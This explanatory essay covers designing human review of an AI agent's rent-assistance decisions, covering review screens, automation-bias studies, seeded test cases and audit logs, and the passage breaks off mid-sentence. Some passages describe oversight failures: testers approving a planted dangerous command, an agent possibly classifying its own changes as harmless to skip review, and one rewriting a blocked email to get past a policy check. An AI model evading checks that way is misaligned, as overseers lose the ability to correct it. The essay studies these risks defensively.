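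Without an "ask for more" option, a reviewer who receives an unreadable payslip has to guess. But reviewers can also use the option to avoid hard cases, so each request needs a deadline and a named person who has to follow it up.

Leaving an option off the screen can do more harm than placing it badly. The UK Home Office has used an Electronic Monitoring Review Tool to help decide whether people on immigration bail should keep wearing a GPS ankle tag. The tool recommended either keeping the tag or switching to a hand-held tracker. According to Privacy International's *Submissions to the Information Commissioner’s Office* (2025), caseworkers' training materials included instructions to consider whether tracking was proportionate at all, but neither the tool's recommendations nor the forms it generated included an option to end tracking. According to official figures the campaign group cites,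 only 0.9% of reviews ended the monitoring during a period of about three months in 2023 when the Home Office used the tool in every quarterly review.

Caseworkers might have kept people on trackers in most of these cases even with the missing option, but that figure still shows why an office should compare the answers on its screen with the decisions the law allows. In rent assistance, for example, the law might allow a partial award or an award for a limited period. If a case calls for one of these, a reviewer who can choose only full payment or refusal can't decide it lawfully, even if she understands it perfectly.

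### When rejecting takes more work than accepting

Another Home Office tool, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), illustrates the problem of unequal effort. IPIC applies fixed rules to immigration records and recommends people for actions such as steps towards removal from the UK or reporting to the authorities digitally. It doesn't use machine learning, but the caseworkers who use it face the same choice as the reviewer in the benefits office.

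A caseworker who rejects a recommendation has to select a reason from a menu and can add a written explanation, but she can accept one without giving a reason. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* argues that this pushes officials towards accepting recommendations without scrutiny, especially when they have a backlog to clear.

In an August 2025 complaint to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), it pointed out that in several versions of IPIC, caseworkers have 20 days to change a rejection but only five to change an acceptance. It argued that these "design nudges", together with thin guidance on how to review a case, may mean that no meaningful human review takes place. Some decisions would then be solely automated and could breach Article 22 of the UK GDPR as it stood at the time.

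In an earlier dispute over access to documents about IPIC, the Home Office said that IPIC only makes recommendations (ICO, *Decision notice*, 2024). The Home Office also said that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations and sets no targets for acceptance or rejection. Accepting a recommendation doesn't carry out the action, because staff still have to enter it in the main casework systems.

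Accepting also creates work, which weakens the comparison somewhat, because a caseworker who wants to save time overall might not find accepting easier. But that work comes later, while the request for a reason appears when she decides. Caseworkers who reject a recommendation also have to update other systems, or IPIC may recommend the same person again.

The Home Office's own evaluation of an IPIC pilot, cited by Privacy International, found a higher acceptance rate than under the previous way of working. A design that discouraged rejection could explain the increase, but so could better recommendations. The evaluation can't distinguish between these explanations without data on how many recommendations were right.

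It also found that caseworkers chose the reason "not listed" disproportionately often, and it recommended changing the list. According to the training materials, the reasons are meant to reveal problems in the rules or the data. Engineers could learn almost nothing from "not listed", so caseworkers were doing extra work for little benefit.

The regulator, the ICO, has not decided whether the human review meets data protection law. Its 2024 notice concerned freedom of information. In it, the ICO accepted the Home Office's explanation that IPIC is not an automated decision-making tool and uses no profiling, and allowed the department to withhold the remaining material. Privacy International objects that the Home Office's own data protection assessment acknowledges profiling.

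Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* reported that the regulator was looking into the 2025 complaint, but included no response from the Home Office. Privacy International's page about the case, *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, listed no outcome as of May 2026.

An office can learn from the design without waiting for a ruling. If accepting takes one click and correcting the income takes three minutes of retyping, a reviewer with six minutes per case loses half her time whenever she makes that correction. It is better to make the correction quicker than to make acceptance slower. She could click the 400 euros on the payslip and mark it as back pay, and the software could then recalculate the income, reverse the result and draft the new letter. The correction should take seconds, so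 that she can spend her time checking the payslip.

### Whether to demand reasons

Asking reviewers for reasons can make them think and help engineers find faults, but it can also become a formality. No experiment has directly compared asking after both answers, after neither, or after a random share, so the office has to choose based on the effort involved and how it wants to use the reasons.

Suppose that writing a reason takes 20 seconds, and that reviewers catch 60% of wrong recommendations and reject 5% of correct ones. They would then disagree with the agent in 775 of 10,000 cases a month.

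| Reasons required for | Cases per month | Time per month | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement only | 775 | 4.3 hours | Makes agreement the easier answer |
| Every answer | 10,000 | 56 hours | Encourages stock phrases |
| No answer | 0 | 0 hours | Gives no insight into the reviewer's thinking |
| A random tenth of all answers | 1,000 | 5.6 hours | Covers few disagreements |

Asking for a reason every time treats agreement and disagreement with the agent equally, but a reviewer who agrees in more than nine cases out of ten will soon paste "income exceeds limit" into every reason field. Asking in a random tenth of cases takes about a tenth of the effort and still treats both answers equally. It would produce only about 78 explanations of disagreements a month, but engineers need fewer of these if the software stores each correction. A record that a reviewer moved 400 euros from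 regular income to back pay gives them more information than "not listed".

The software should ask for a written reason only after the reviewer has chosen her answer. If she knows from the start that a case is in the sample, she may take care with that one and rush the other nine. The software should also draw the sample without regard to her answer. Writing the reason may make her realise that she never looked at the payslip. She should then be free to change her answer, and the software should keep both answers.

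Applicants have a right to reasons, so a refusal letter has to explain the refusal whether the reviewer agreed with the agent or overruled it. The software can draft this explanation from the facts the reviewer has checked and the rule that applies, so that refusals don't take much longer than awards. Otherwise, removing the pressure to agree with the agent would leave reviewers with a new pressure to award, because awards would be quicker.

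For the benefits office, the best choice seems to be to require reasons in a random tenth of cases, store corrections and include an optional comment box. This is a judgement about likely behaviour, and the office should stop requiring reasons if they turn out to be copied text.

### Tying the approval to one exact action

The payment program rejects any request that differs from what the reviewer approved. To support this check, the screen must show her the same action that the program will carry out.

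Hossain and colleagues propose that the screen take the tool, file and recipient from a trusted record of the pending action, never from the agent's description. They also want the software to check again if any of these details change after the review. In the benefits office, the screen should display the actual letter and payment request, because the agent might summarize the request as "award as calculated" when it contains an old amount.

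The office can tie the approval to the action as follows:

1. Before the screen opens, the software freezes a copy of the proposed action, including the case number, the outcome, the amount, the start date and the text of the letter. It also notes which facts and which version of the rules the result depends on.
2. It calculates a fingerprint of this copy, a short code that would almost certainly differ if even one character were different.
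3. When the reviewer accepts, the software stores the fingerprint with her decision.
4. Just before the letter or payment goes out, the sending program calculates the fingerprint again from what it is about to send and from the current facts and rules. If the two codes differ, the approval lapses and nothing goes out.

The fourth step covers changes to the grounds for the decision as well as changes to the action. Suppose the reviewer approves a refusal letter at 10:42 and the applicant uploads a corrected payslip at 11:15, before the letter goes out. The letter has not changed, but her reason for approving it may no longer apply. The software should therefore hold the letter when a new document arrives, until someone has checked whether the document affects the decision.

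But if every change cancelled the approval, reviewers would get repeated requests so often that they might start to accept them unread. The office should leave details that don't affect the refusal, such as a new telephone number, out of the fingerprint. It should list these details in advance in ordinary code, because an agent that could classify its own changes as harmless could avoid the second review.

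When an approval lapses, the screen should show the old and new versions side by side and mark what changed, so the reviewer can focus on the new payslip instead of repeating the whole check. Several participants in the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wanted this kind of comparison when the agent revised its plan.

An approval should also expire after a fixed period, such as two working days. If a fault delays a letter for three weeks, the applicant's income may change in that time without the office receiving any new document. Each approval should cover only one case. A button that accepts 30 refusals at once would let someone create 30 valid fingerprints without reading the case files.

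### A worked screen

The warehouse worker's payslip contains more than one type of pay, so his case has a warning sign and the reviewer judges the income before she sees the recommendation. The first view shows the rule, an image of the payslip and an empty field with the question "How much of this income counts?" She sees the line for 400 euros of back pay and enters 1,750 euros. The screen then shows the rest of the case.

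| Part of the screen, from top to bottom | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Rule | Only regular monthly income counts. The limit is 1,900 euros. |
| Difference | You entered 1,750 euros. The agent used 2,150 euros. The result depends on this figure. |
| Recommendation | Refuse, because 2,150 euros exceeds the limit. |
| Assumption | The agent counted all March pay as regular income. Nobody has verified this. |
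| Deciding facts | Total pay 2,150 euros and back pay 400 euros, each with a link to its line on the payslip |
| Other facts | The remaining fields, with doubtful or missing values first |
| Consequence | If you accept, the refusal letter goes out today and no rent payment starts. |
| Answers | Accept, change, reject, ask for more |

The four buttons are the same size, and the screen opens with none of them selected. A link at the bottom opens the agent's steps, so she can look up how it reached a value.

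She chooses "change" and marks the 400 euros as back pay. The software recalculates the income, applies the rule again and replaces the refusal with an award of 300 euros a month. The award is a new action, so her click on "change" doesn't approve it. The screen shows the new letter, amount and start date, and states the new consequence: "If you accept, the award letter goes out today and monthly payments of 300 euros begin." She checks the rent and the other facts that determine the amount, then accepts.

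The software now stores the fingerprint of the award. The case is in the randomly selected tenth of cases, so a text field appears and she writes, "March pay includes 400 euros of back pay, which doesn't count." If the agent later drafts a payment of 350 euros, the software will return the case to her and show the two amounts side by side.

The screen works less well if she reads only the total on the payslip and enters 2,150 euros herself. The screen then shows no difference from the agent's figure, and the agreement may make her more confident in the wrong refusal. She can still see the assumption and the separate line for back pay, but she has to read them and connect them with the rule.

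## Keeping reviewers able to catch errors, and measuring whether they do

The office can't tell from its ordinary logs how often reviewers miss something like the back pay, because a missed error and a correct recommendation are both logged as acceptances.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study that tested whether people notice a dangerous request. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do programming tasks with Claude Code, which asked for permission as it worked. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command. The displayed text was fake, so nothing dangerous could run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked the command.

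Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. This looks like approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the command appeared. Testers who click quickly get through more requests, so the late group may have included more hasty people.

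In real use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's single permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Most commands are harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. The difference suggests that people review more carefully when they have something substantial to judge, although a user may also reject a sound plan because she wants something else.

The benefits office can't use 13.6% as an estimate of its own catch rate. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where none of their own code was at risk, and they didn't know which behaviour the study was measuring. A benefits reviewer knows that finding errors is her job, but a refusal based on the wrong income looks much less alarming than a dangerous command. Anthropic also sells the automated alternative that the study favours.

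### What professionals do with wrong advice

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the benefits office. The participants were 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles who help people apply for food assistance. The researchers gave each of them 45 multiple-choice questions about the rules. A control group worked alone, and the others saw chatbot suggestions whose accuracy the researchers had set at between 53% and 100%.

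The chatbot's suggestions raised caseworkers' average accuracy from 49% to 70%. But on easy questions, which 75% of the control group answered correctly, only about 30% of caseworkers were right after seeing a wrong suggestion. This comparison includes only four easy questions, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. The caseworkers also couldn't tell a good chatbot from a bad one. The correlation between the chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship.

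The caseworkers also ignored correct advice. Even with a chatbot that was always right, they answered only 65% of the hard questions correctly. They deal with many programmes and don't decide claims themselves, so specialists who apply one set of rules all day may do better.

General training in AI doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, while those given recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. About 70% of participants chose to consult the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers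 Clinicians Wrong*. Every doctor had the training, so the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

Sources can make wrong advice more persuasive. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 doctors in dermatology answer questions alone and then again with an AI's answer and its citations. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong, doctors kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases where they judged that no citation supported the AI, but in only 8 of 23 where they thought one did. These numbers are small, but the back pay case is similar. The link from 2,150 euros to the payslip works, and it makes the wrong refusal look well supported.

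Doctors who edit AI-drafted messages to patients miss errors too. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes a simulation in which 20 primary care doctors reviewed 18 drafts, four of which contained significant errors. At least 13 of the 20 missed each error, and only one doctor corrected all four, but 90% said they trusted the AI's performance. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that doctors in real pilots used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they used. This suggests that they checked drafts more actively than the doctors in the simulation, though a doctor can edit a draft without correcting its errors, for example by rewriting the greeting but not a wrong dose.

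In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists gave up a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. This looks much milder than some other results, but the 560 include assessments in which the AI was right, so 7% isn't the share of wrong advice that they followed. The tasks, error rates and ways of counting differ so much that the benefits office can't use the catch rate from any of these experiments to estimate its own.

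### Why rare errors are harder to notice

Errors were common in many of these experiments. Half of the recommendations available to the treatment group in Pakistan were wrong, compared with one in 20 at the benefits office.

Suppose 60% of wrong recommendations and 10% of correct ones come with some oddity in the file, such as an unusually high payslip. If 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, the reviewer sees an oddity in 30 wrong cases and 95 correct ones, so a recommendation with an oddity has a 24% chance (30 / 125) of being wrong. In an experiment where half of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, that chance would be 86% (300 / 350). A reviewer who objects only when an error seems more likely than not would therefore object in the experiment but accept in the office, on the same evidence.

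Rarity also affects how long she looks. After dozens of files with unsurprising payslips, opening the next payslip seems less worthwhile. People miss things more often when they are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) warns that people who see the same low share of rare cases may make the same mistakes, in which case adding more people doesn't cancel out the errors.

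She also gets little feedback, because a wrong refusal doesn't trigger a failed test. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) observed 36 people working with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect. Participants readily identified faulty work when a test visibly failed, but often missed defects that the tests didn't reveal, and many of them remained highly confident.

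### Why the override rate proves little

Managers can easily see the override rate, the share of all recommendations that reviewers change or reject. It mixes two quite different things. If p is the share of wrong recommendations, d the catch rate and f the false rejection rate, then:

override rate = p × d + (1 − p) × f

The office knows the left side of this equation but none of the three quantities on the right, so very different reviewers can have the same override rate. Suppose three reviewers each handle 10,000 cases over several months, and each sees 500 wrong recommendations. Anna rejects exactly those 500. Ben rejects 500 cases at random, so he catches 5% of the errors, or 25. Anna and Ben both accept 95% of recommendations. Carla catches 60% of the errors and rejects 5% of the correct recommendations.

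| | Anna | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations changed or rejected | 500 | 500 | 775 |
| Errors caught | 500 | 25 | 300 |
| Correct recommendations changed or rejected | 0 | 475 | 475 |
| Override rate | 5% | 5% | 7.75% |
| Catch rate | 100% | 5% | 60% |
| False rejection rate | 0% | 5% | 5% |

A manager who sees only the override rate can't tell Anna from Ben, and may think Carla is needlessly difficult. Trends in the rate are no easier to interpret, because if the agent improved and only 2% of its recommendations were wrong, Carla's override rate would fall to 6.1% without any change in her work.

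A very low override rate can still be informative, as the ten-second reviews showed, but only if the office knows from another source how often its agent is wrong.

### Measuring the catch rate with seeded cases

A seeded case is a test case with a known error, placed among real cases. Because the office knows the correct answer, it can count how many of these errors its reviewers catch.

Suppose it adds 100 seeded cases in a month. They take ten hours to review, and reviewers catch 60 of the errors. The best estimate of the catch rate is 60%, but another 100 cases would probably give a somewhat different figure. A 95% confidence interval shows how large this uncertainty is. One standard method, the Wilson interval, includes every true catch rate d for which the observed 60% lies within 1.96 standard errors:

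|0.60 − d| ≤ 1.96 × √(d × (1 − d) / 100)

Solving for d gives a range from about 50% to 69%. Even the lower end is well above the 25% break-even rate from the earlier cost calculation. But the test is too small to detect modest changes. If reviewers caught only 48 errors the next month, chance alone could explain the drop.

The test is even less precise for individual reviewers. With eight reviewers, each would see about 12 seeded cases a month. Someone who caught eight of 12 would have an interval from about 39% to 86%, so a ranking based on one month's results would mostly reflect luck. After a year and 150 cases, the margin for someone with a 60% catch rate would be about eight percentage points either way. The calculation for the whole office treats the 100 answers as independent, so it understates the uncertainty if two reviewers account for most of the misses.

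The types of error seeded matter as much as their number. Suppose 50 of the seeded cases contain misread figures and the other 50 reach wrong conclusions by applying a rule to the wrong income. Reviewers might catch 45 of the misread figures but only 15 (30%) of the wrong conclusions, again 60 in total. If most of the agent's real mistakes are wrong conclusions, the real catch rate falls below 60%, towards 30%. The office should model its seeded errors on mistakes it has found in practice, include wrong awards as well as wrong refusals, and report the catch rate for each type.

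To estimate the false rejection rate, it can also add closed cases whose recommendations were correct. Otherwise, reviewers could improve their catch rate just by rejecting more recommendations.

### Keeping seeded cases away from applicants

The office should never put an error into a live claim and rely on someone to remove it later. If the reviewer missed it and the safeguard failed, a real applicant would lose rent money because of a test. A safer procedure uses copies:

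1. Test staff copy a closed case, replace the names, addresses and account numbers, move all dates forward by the same interval and insert one error.
2. The copy receives a case number that the letter, payment and email programs refuse to process. The reviewer's screen doesn't reveal which numbers these are.
3. If the reviewer asks for another document, the software returns a prepared reply and contacts nobody.
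4. Once she has confirmed her answer, the screen tells her that this was a test and shows her the error if she missed it.
5. Every night, a program checks that no seeded case has produced a letter or payment or entered the office's statistics.

Removing names doesn't always make a case anonymous, since an unusual family or employer can identify someone. The office therefore needs a legal basis for reusing the file, or it can invent an applicant. Inventing one is safer but harder to do convincingly. The office should also schedule extra hours for the tests so that real applicants don't wait longer.

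Reviewers should know that the office uses seeded cases, but not which ones. Secret tests would damage trust as soon as someone discovered them. Announced tests may make reviewers more careful, which is a benefit as long as the tests continue. The feedback may also help. One user interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues recalled that a made-up citation "snapped me out of it" and prompted more checking, but the researchers didn't know whether the effect lasts.

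Adding 100 seeded cases a month raises the share of cases with errors only from 5% to 5.9%. Adding many more might keep errors from feeling rare to reviewers. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* investigates this idea with images of white blood cells, by varying how often the rare type appears among the images with known answers. In a benefits office, a much higher share of cases with errors could also raise the false rejection rate, so the office would need to track both that rate and how often reviewers catch errors.

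### Blind second review and appeals

Seeded cases test only the errors that somebody thought of. To find others, the office can have a second person decide a random sample of confirmed cases from the original documents, without seeing the agent's recommendation or the first reviewer's answer. Seeing either could expose her to the same automation bias. When the two decisions differ, a senior colleague decides which is right.

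*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) describes a thorough audit in SNAP, the US food assistance programme. Every state draws a random sample of households each month, and auditors re-examine their files, interview the recipients again and collect new information. They can therefore discover income that an applicant never reported, which rereading the same documents wouldn't reveal.

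Random samples have to be large because wrong decisions are rare. If reviewers catch 60% of the agent's errors, 200 wrong decisions a month still go out, or 2%. A sample of 200 cases would contain about four of them, which gives an interval from about 0.8% to 5%, or 80 to 500 wrong decisions a month. At the upper end, reviewers would be catching none of the agent's errors. A year's sample of 2,400 cases with 48 errors would narrow the range to between 1.5% and 2.6%.

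Two reviewers can still agree on a wrong answer. If each independently misses 40% of errors, both will miss 16% of them, or up to 40% if they find the same things difficult. The second reviewers also need checking, as the poor ratings of the Home Office's quality assessors showed.

Counting appeals takes no extra work, and each successful one reveals a real mistake that harmed somebody. But hardly anyone appeals against being paid too much. Many people who are wrongly refused don't appeal either, because they don't understand the letter, can't get advice or have more urgent problems. Suppose 100 of the 200 wrong decisions are refusals and one in ten of those applicants appeals. The office learns of ten errors, perhaps months later. If that number falls, decisions may have improved or the letter may have become more discouraging. Appeals are therefore more useful as a source of realistic errors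 for seeded cases than as a measure of the catch rate.

### Staffing the review

Eight people share the 1,000 hours of review a month, at 125 hours each. Each person reviews 1,250 cases a month, which is about 60 cases and six hours of reviewing a day over 21 working days.

Eight people are enough only if nobody is ill and nobody has other work. If one person is away for a month, either the other seven have 5.25 minutes per case or 1,250 cases have to wait. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure didn't make pathologists give up correct judgements more often, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

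Measurement also takes staff time. If deciding a case from the documents takes 20 minutes, a blind second review of 200 cases takes 67 hours a month. The seeded cases with errors add ten hours, and four hours of training for each of eight reviewers adds 32. These bring the total to 1,109 hours, so the office needs nine people and should have a tenth to cover absences.

The office also has to check whether six minutes is enough. Chohlas-Wood cites one US state where experienced staff needed under five minutes to check a food assistance case for income errors and about 7.5 minutes for a broader check. These were second checks of cases a caseworker had already processed, so they aren't an exact match, but they suggest six minutes allows a focused check of income and little more. If reviewers who open every document regularly need eight minutes, the office needs 1,333 hours of review, or about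 11 people.

When an office reviews only some of its cases, small differences between agents can have large effects on staffing. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, one needed human review of 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%.

Understaffing can also drive more employees to leave, which worsens the shortage. The Roosevelt Institute's *AI and Government Workers* reports that after a US state automated its benefits work, refusals rose by 50% and the remaining employees had to correct the mistakes. Many of them burned out and left the profession.

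### Training, rotation and loss of skill

The results from the doctors in Pakistan show that general lessons about AI aren't enough. Reviewers probably gain more from practising on the errors their own agent makes. A new reviewer could work through 50 closed cases, half of them with an error by the agent, and see the correct answer after each one. Later she also needs practice at a realistic error rate, because errors are easier to find when she expects them in half the files.

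Warnings about particular cases may also help. In the trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors trained in AI assessed six cases, again with deliberate errors in three of the recommendations. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with an interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The trial doesn't show what happens when the light is green but the recommendation is wrong, which is the case an office should worry about most when the error rate is 5%.

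Better information doesn't always change behaviour as planned. In *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026), caseworkers in public employment agencies received predictions of how long jobseekers would remain unemployed. The caseworkers changed how they worked, but not as the experiment's designers intended. The office should therefore repeat its seeded test after every change in training or warnings.

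Experience offers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. The review article *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

This makes loss of skill a serious concern. People who learned by deciding cases themselves may lose their skill when they only confirm recommendations, and new staff may never acquire it. In her work on the "ironies of automation", the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how automation takes away the routine practice people need to step in when it fails. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues said their coding skills were "getting rusty". But such reports don't measure how much skill people lose,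 and caseworkers may differ from programmers.

Rotation is a reasonable precaution, although none of these experiments tested it. Each of nine reviewers could do 22 of the 200 blind second reviews a month, about seven hours of deciding cases without the agent. That would keep them in practice and break up long runs of confirmations. The office could also measure skill loss by checking whether their unaided decisions become less accurate over the years. Reviewers should also spend some time on appeals, where they would see what happens to people after a wrong refusal.

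### Authority to refuse, and blame

A reviewer needs to be able to reject a recommendation without asking her manager, take longer over a difficult case, and decline to confirm a recommendation she hasn't had time to check. If three refusals in one morning involve payslips with back pay, she should also be able to stop all such refusals until an engineer has looked at the rule. These powers are of little use if the office also sets a daily quota or asks her to justify her override rate.

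Paying people for disagreeing would be a mistake as well. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) found that a flat bonus for independent effort made results worse, because people also worked independently where the AI was better. Some collected the bonus and then copied the AI's advice. A bonus that applied mainly where human judgement was most valuable improved results. In casework, paying for the time a careful review takes seems simpler.

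The office's figures support the objection that reviewers take the blame for systems they don't control. Each of the eight reviewers sees about 62 wrong recommendations a month. A reviewer who catches 60% of them, which may be a respectable result, still signs about 25 wrong decisions. If the newspapers report one of these, punishing her would make no sense, because the office knew that reviewers would miss some errors when it chose the agent, the caseload and the screen.

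The office's management should therefore answer for the expected number of missed errors and publish it. The agent's supplier should answer for known faults that it leaves uncorrected. A reviewer can fairly be held responsible for her own conduct, such as confirming cases she hasn't opened, if she had the time and authority to do otherwise. She shouldn't answer for harm that the agent did before she saw the case. The office should use seeded cases to improve training and the screen, not to discipline reviewers who miss them.

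### Replacing weak human review with automated review

In Anthropic's study, an automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%, and its results didn't get worse in longer sessions. It blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked only six that it allowed. If human review catches 14% of errors and costs far more than the automated check, there may seem to be little practical reason to keep it.

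However, Anthropic gives no false rejection rate for this experiment, and even a useless check that blocked everything would score 100%. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review. But users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes, and another model graded the harm. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves.

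Broader research gives some support to the case for automation. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, most of them with older kinds of AI. On average, people working with AI performed 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Working together reduced performance when the AI was better than the people and improved it when the people were better.

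The same researchers repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to find and evaluate 420 papers. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but again did worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone, this time by 0.35 standard deviations. The second result comes from the minority of experiments that also tested the AI alone, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work.

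The benefits office could show the same pattern. The agent alone is right in 95% of cases. Reviewers like Carla correct 300 of its 500 errors but reject 475 correct recommendations, so the accuracy of their first answers is lower, at 93.25%. But a false rejection mostly means that a colleague has to decide the case again, whereas a missed error can leave someone unable to pay their rent. Average accuracy counts both equally, so the office can't use it to decide whether to keep its reviewers.

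Some studies of real tasks also favour keeping people. Worledge and colleagues found that people who checked default judgments with AI help caught most of the AI's mistakes. For most legal requirements, they did better than either unassisted people or the AI alone. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) randomly gave child protection workers access to an algorithm to help them decide which reports to investigate, and child injuries fell by 29%. The workers paid closer attention to information that complemented the algorithm's. In the paper's simulations, people and the algorithm together outperformed the algorithm alone. A study cited in *For the record* found that human editing reduced significant errors in medical notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%.

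An automated reviewer has its own blind spots. It can compare a payslip with the form, but as Chohlas-Wood points out, it can't flag income that leaves no trace in the file. A person who notices that an applicant's rent exceeds his stated income can call him and ask. Dangerous commands are also easier to define than unfair refusals, so scoring 89% on the commands is little evidence that an automated reviewer would catch the refusals. Replacing the human reviewer would also make a refusal a solely automated decision, which has legal consequences.

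The office could instead have an automated check point out possible errors and leave the decision to a person. Chohlas-Wood simulated this for food assistance. Under the main assumptions, it cost about seven times as much to have staff search the cases with the highest predicted risk as to combine those predictions with AI flags for specific discrepancies. The simulation assumes that the AI flags 80% of the errors visible in the file and that 80% of its flags are correct, but no trial has yet confirmed those figures for this task.

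A reviewer adds more to an automated check when the two miss different errors. If the automated check caught 80% of errors and the reviewer independently caught 60%, together they would miss only 8%. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) considers the combination most dangerous when people defer to wrong outputs, because both checks then fail together. In Anthropic's study, testers blocked six of the 116 dangerous commands that the automated check allowed. They would have blocked about 16 if they had been as good with these as with the rest. Similarly, in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), unaided people were right 19.3% of the time on 76 difficult questions that the AI had answered wrongly, and AI help didn't significantly improve this.

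The benefits office can find out what its own reviewers add by giving them and the automated check the same seeded cases and recording which errors each catches. If the check finds most of the errors that reviewers miss, the office should add it and give reviewers more time for problems that software can't detect. If reviewers still catch hardly any of the remaining errors after better training, smaller caseloads and a better screen, their confirmations provide almost no protection, and the office should stop using the agent for refusals until it has a review that works.

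## What the record of one decision must contain

Seeded cases measure how often reviewers catch errors, but an appeal concerns a single case. Suppose the reviewer had missed the back pay and the warehouse worker appealed a year later. By then the office may have replaced the model and changed the income limit, and the reviewer may have left. Whoever hears the appeal would have to rely on the record.

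### The auditor's five questions

An auditor needs to know what happened, in what context, whether the rules allowed it, who was responsible and whether the evidence is trustworthy. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) turns these questions into five properties that an agent system needs.

They also distinguish accountability, auditability and auditing. The goal is accountability, meaning that an auditor can determine whether the system followed its rules and who was responsible if it didn't. Auditability is the property that makes this possible, and auditing is reconstructing events from the evidence the system has kept. The office can hire an auditor at any time, but it has to build in auditability before the case arrives. If the software never stored the income figure that the agent compared with the limit, and the figure left no trace elsewhere, no later analysis can recover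 it.

| Question | Property | In the warehouse worker's case |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Action recoverability | Which income did the agent compare with the limit? |
| In what context? | Lifecycle coverage | Did anything fail or change before the final decision? |
| Was it allowed? | Policy checkability | Did a valid approval precede the payment? |
| Who was responsible? | Responsibility attribution | Who or what supplied the wrong income, and who corrected it? |
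| Can the evidence be trusted? | Evidence integrity | Could someone have altered the entries after the appeal? |

A log can cover every relevant action and still omit details an auditor needs. Suppose ten actions in a case matter under the office's rules, and an auditor needs five fields to reconstruct each one. A log that records only the tool's name and the time for all ten actions has complete coverage but holds only 20 of the 50 fields. The auditor can see that the agent called the rule program but not which income it used.

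Software often logs only the attempt that worked, so the record can lose context. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, runs into a policy check, rewrites the message and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. If the log shows only the approved email, an auditor can't tell whether the agent corrected a mistake or found a way around the check. A gap in the log is also ambiguous, because either nothing happened or something happened and wasn't recorded. The software can make gaps less ambiguous by logging the start and end of every phase, even if nothing happens in between.

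A gateway between the agent and its tools can collect much of this evidence with little delay. Nian and colleagues tested one such gateway, Aegis, which stores each tool call with its full inputs, output, time and the decision to allow or block it. Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a language model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond. However, the research group that tested Aegis also built it, and the group hasn't yet shown a complete audit of a working system.

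The framework also covers only rules that a program can check, such as "approval must come before payment." It does not cover "the reviewer must really consider the evidence," although the law depends on this. The record can help a court judge whether the reviewer did so, but no program can determine it from the log.

### How one missing field blocks a check

Suppose the reviewer approves an award of 300 euros a month at 10:42. The applicant uploads a new payslip at 11:15, so the approval lapses. The reviewer checks the payslip and approves the same award again at 11:40, and the payment program starts the payment a minute later.

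The office requires a valid approval for every payment. The log contains a lapsed approval, a valid one and the payment, with the correct case number, amount and times. But the payment entry has no approval identifier, so the auditor can't tell which approval the payment program relied on. If it relied on the lapsed one, its check is broken and it might pay someone else based on outdated facts.

Nian and colleagues state the general problem as a proposition. Let F be the set of fields needed to check a rule, and let F₁ to Fₙ be the fields that the log preserves for each of the n steps that could help to decide it. An auditor can decide whether the system followed the rule only if

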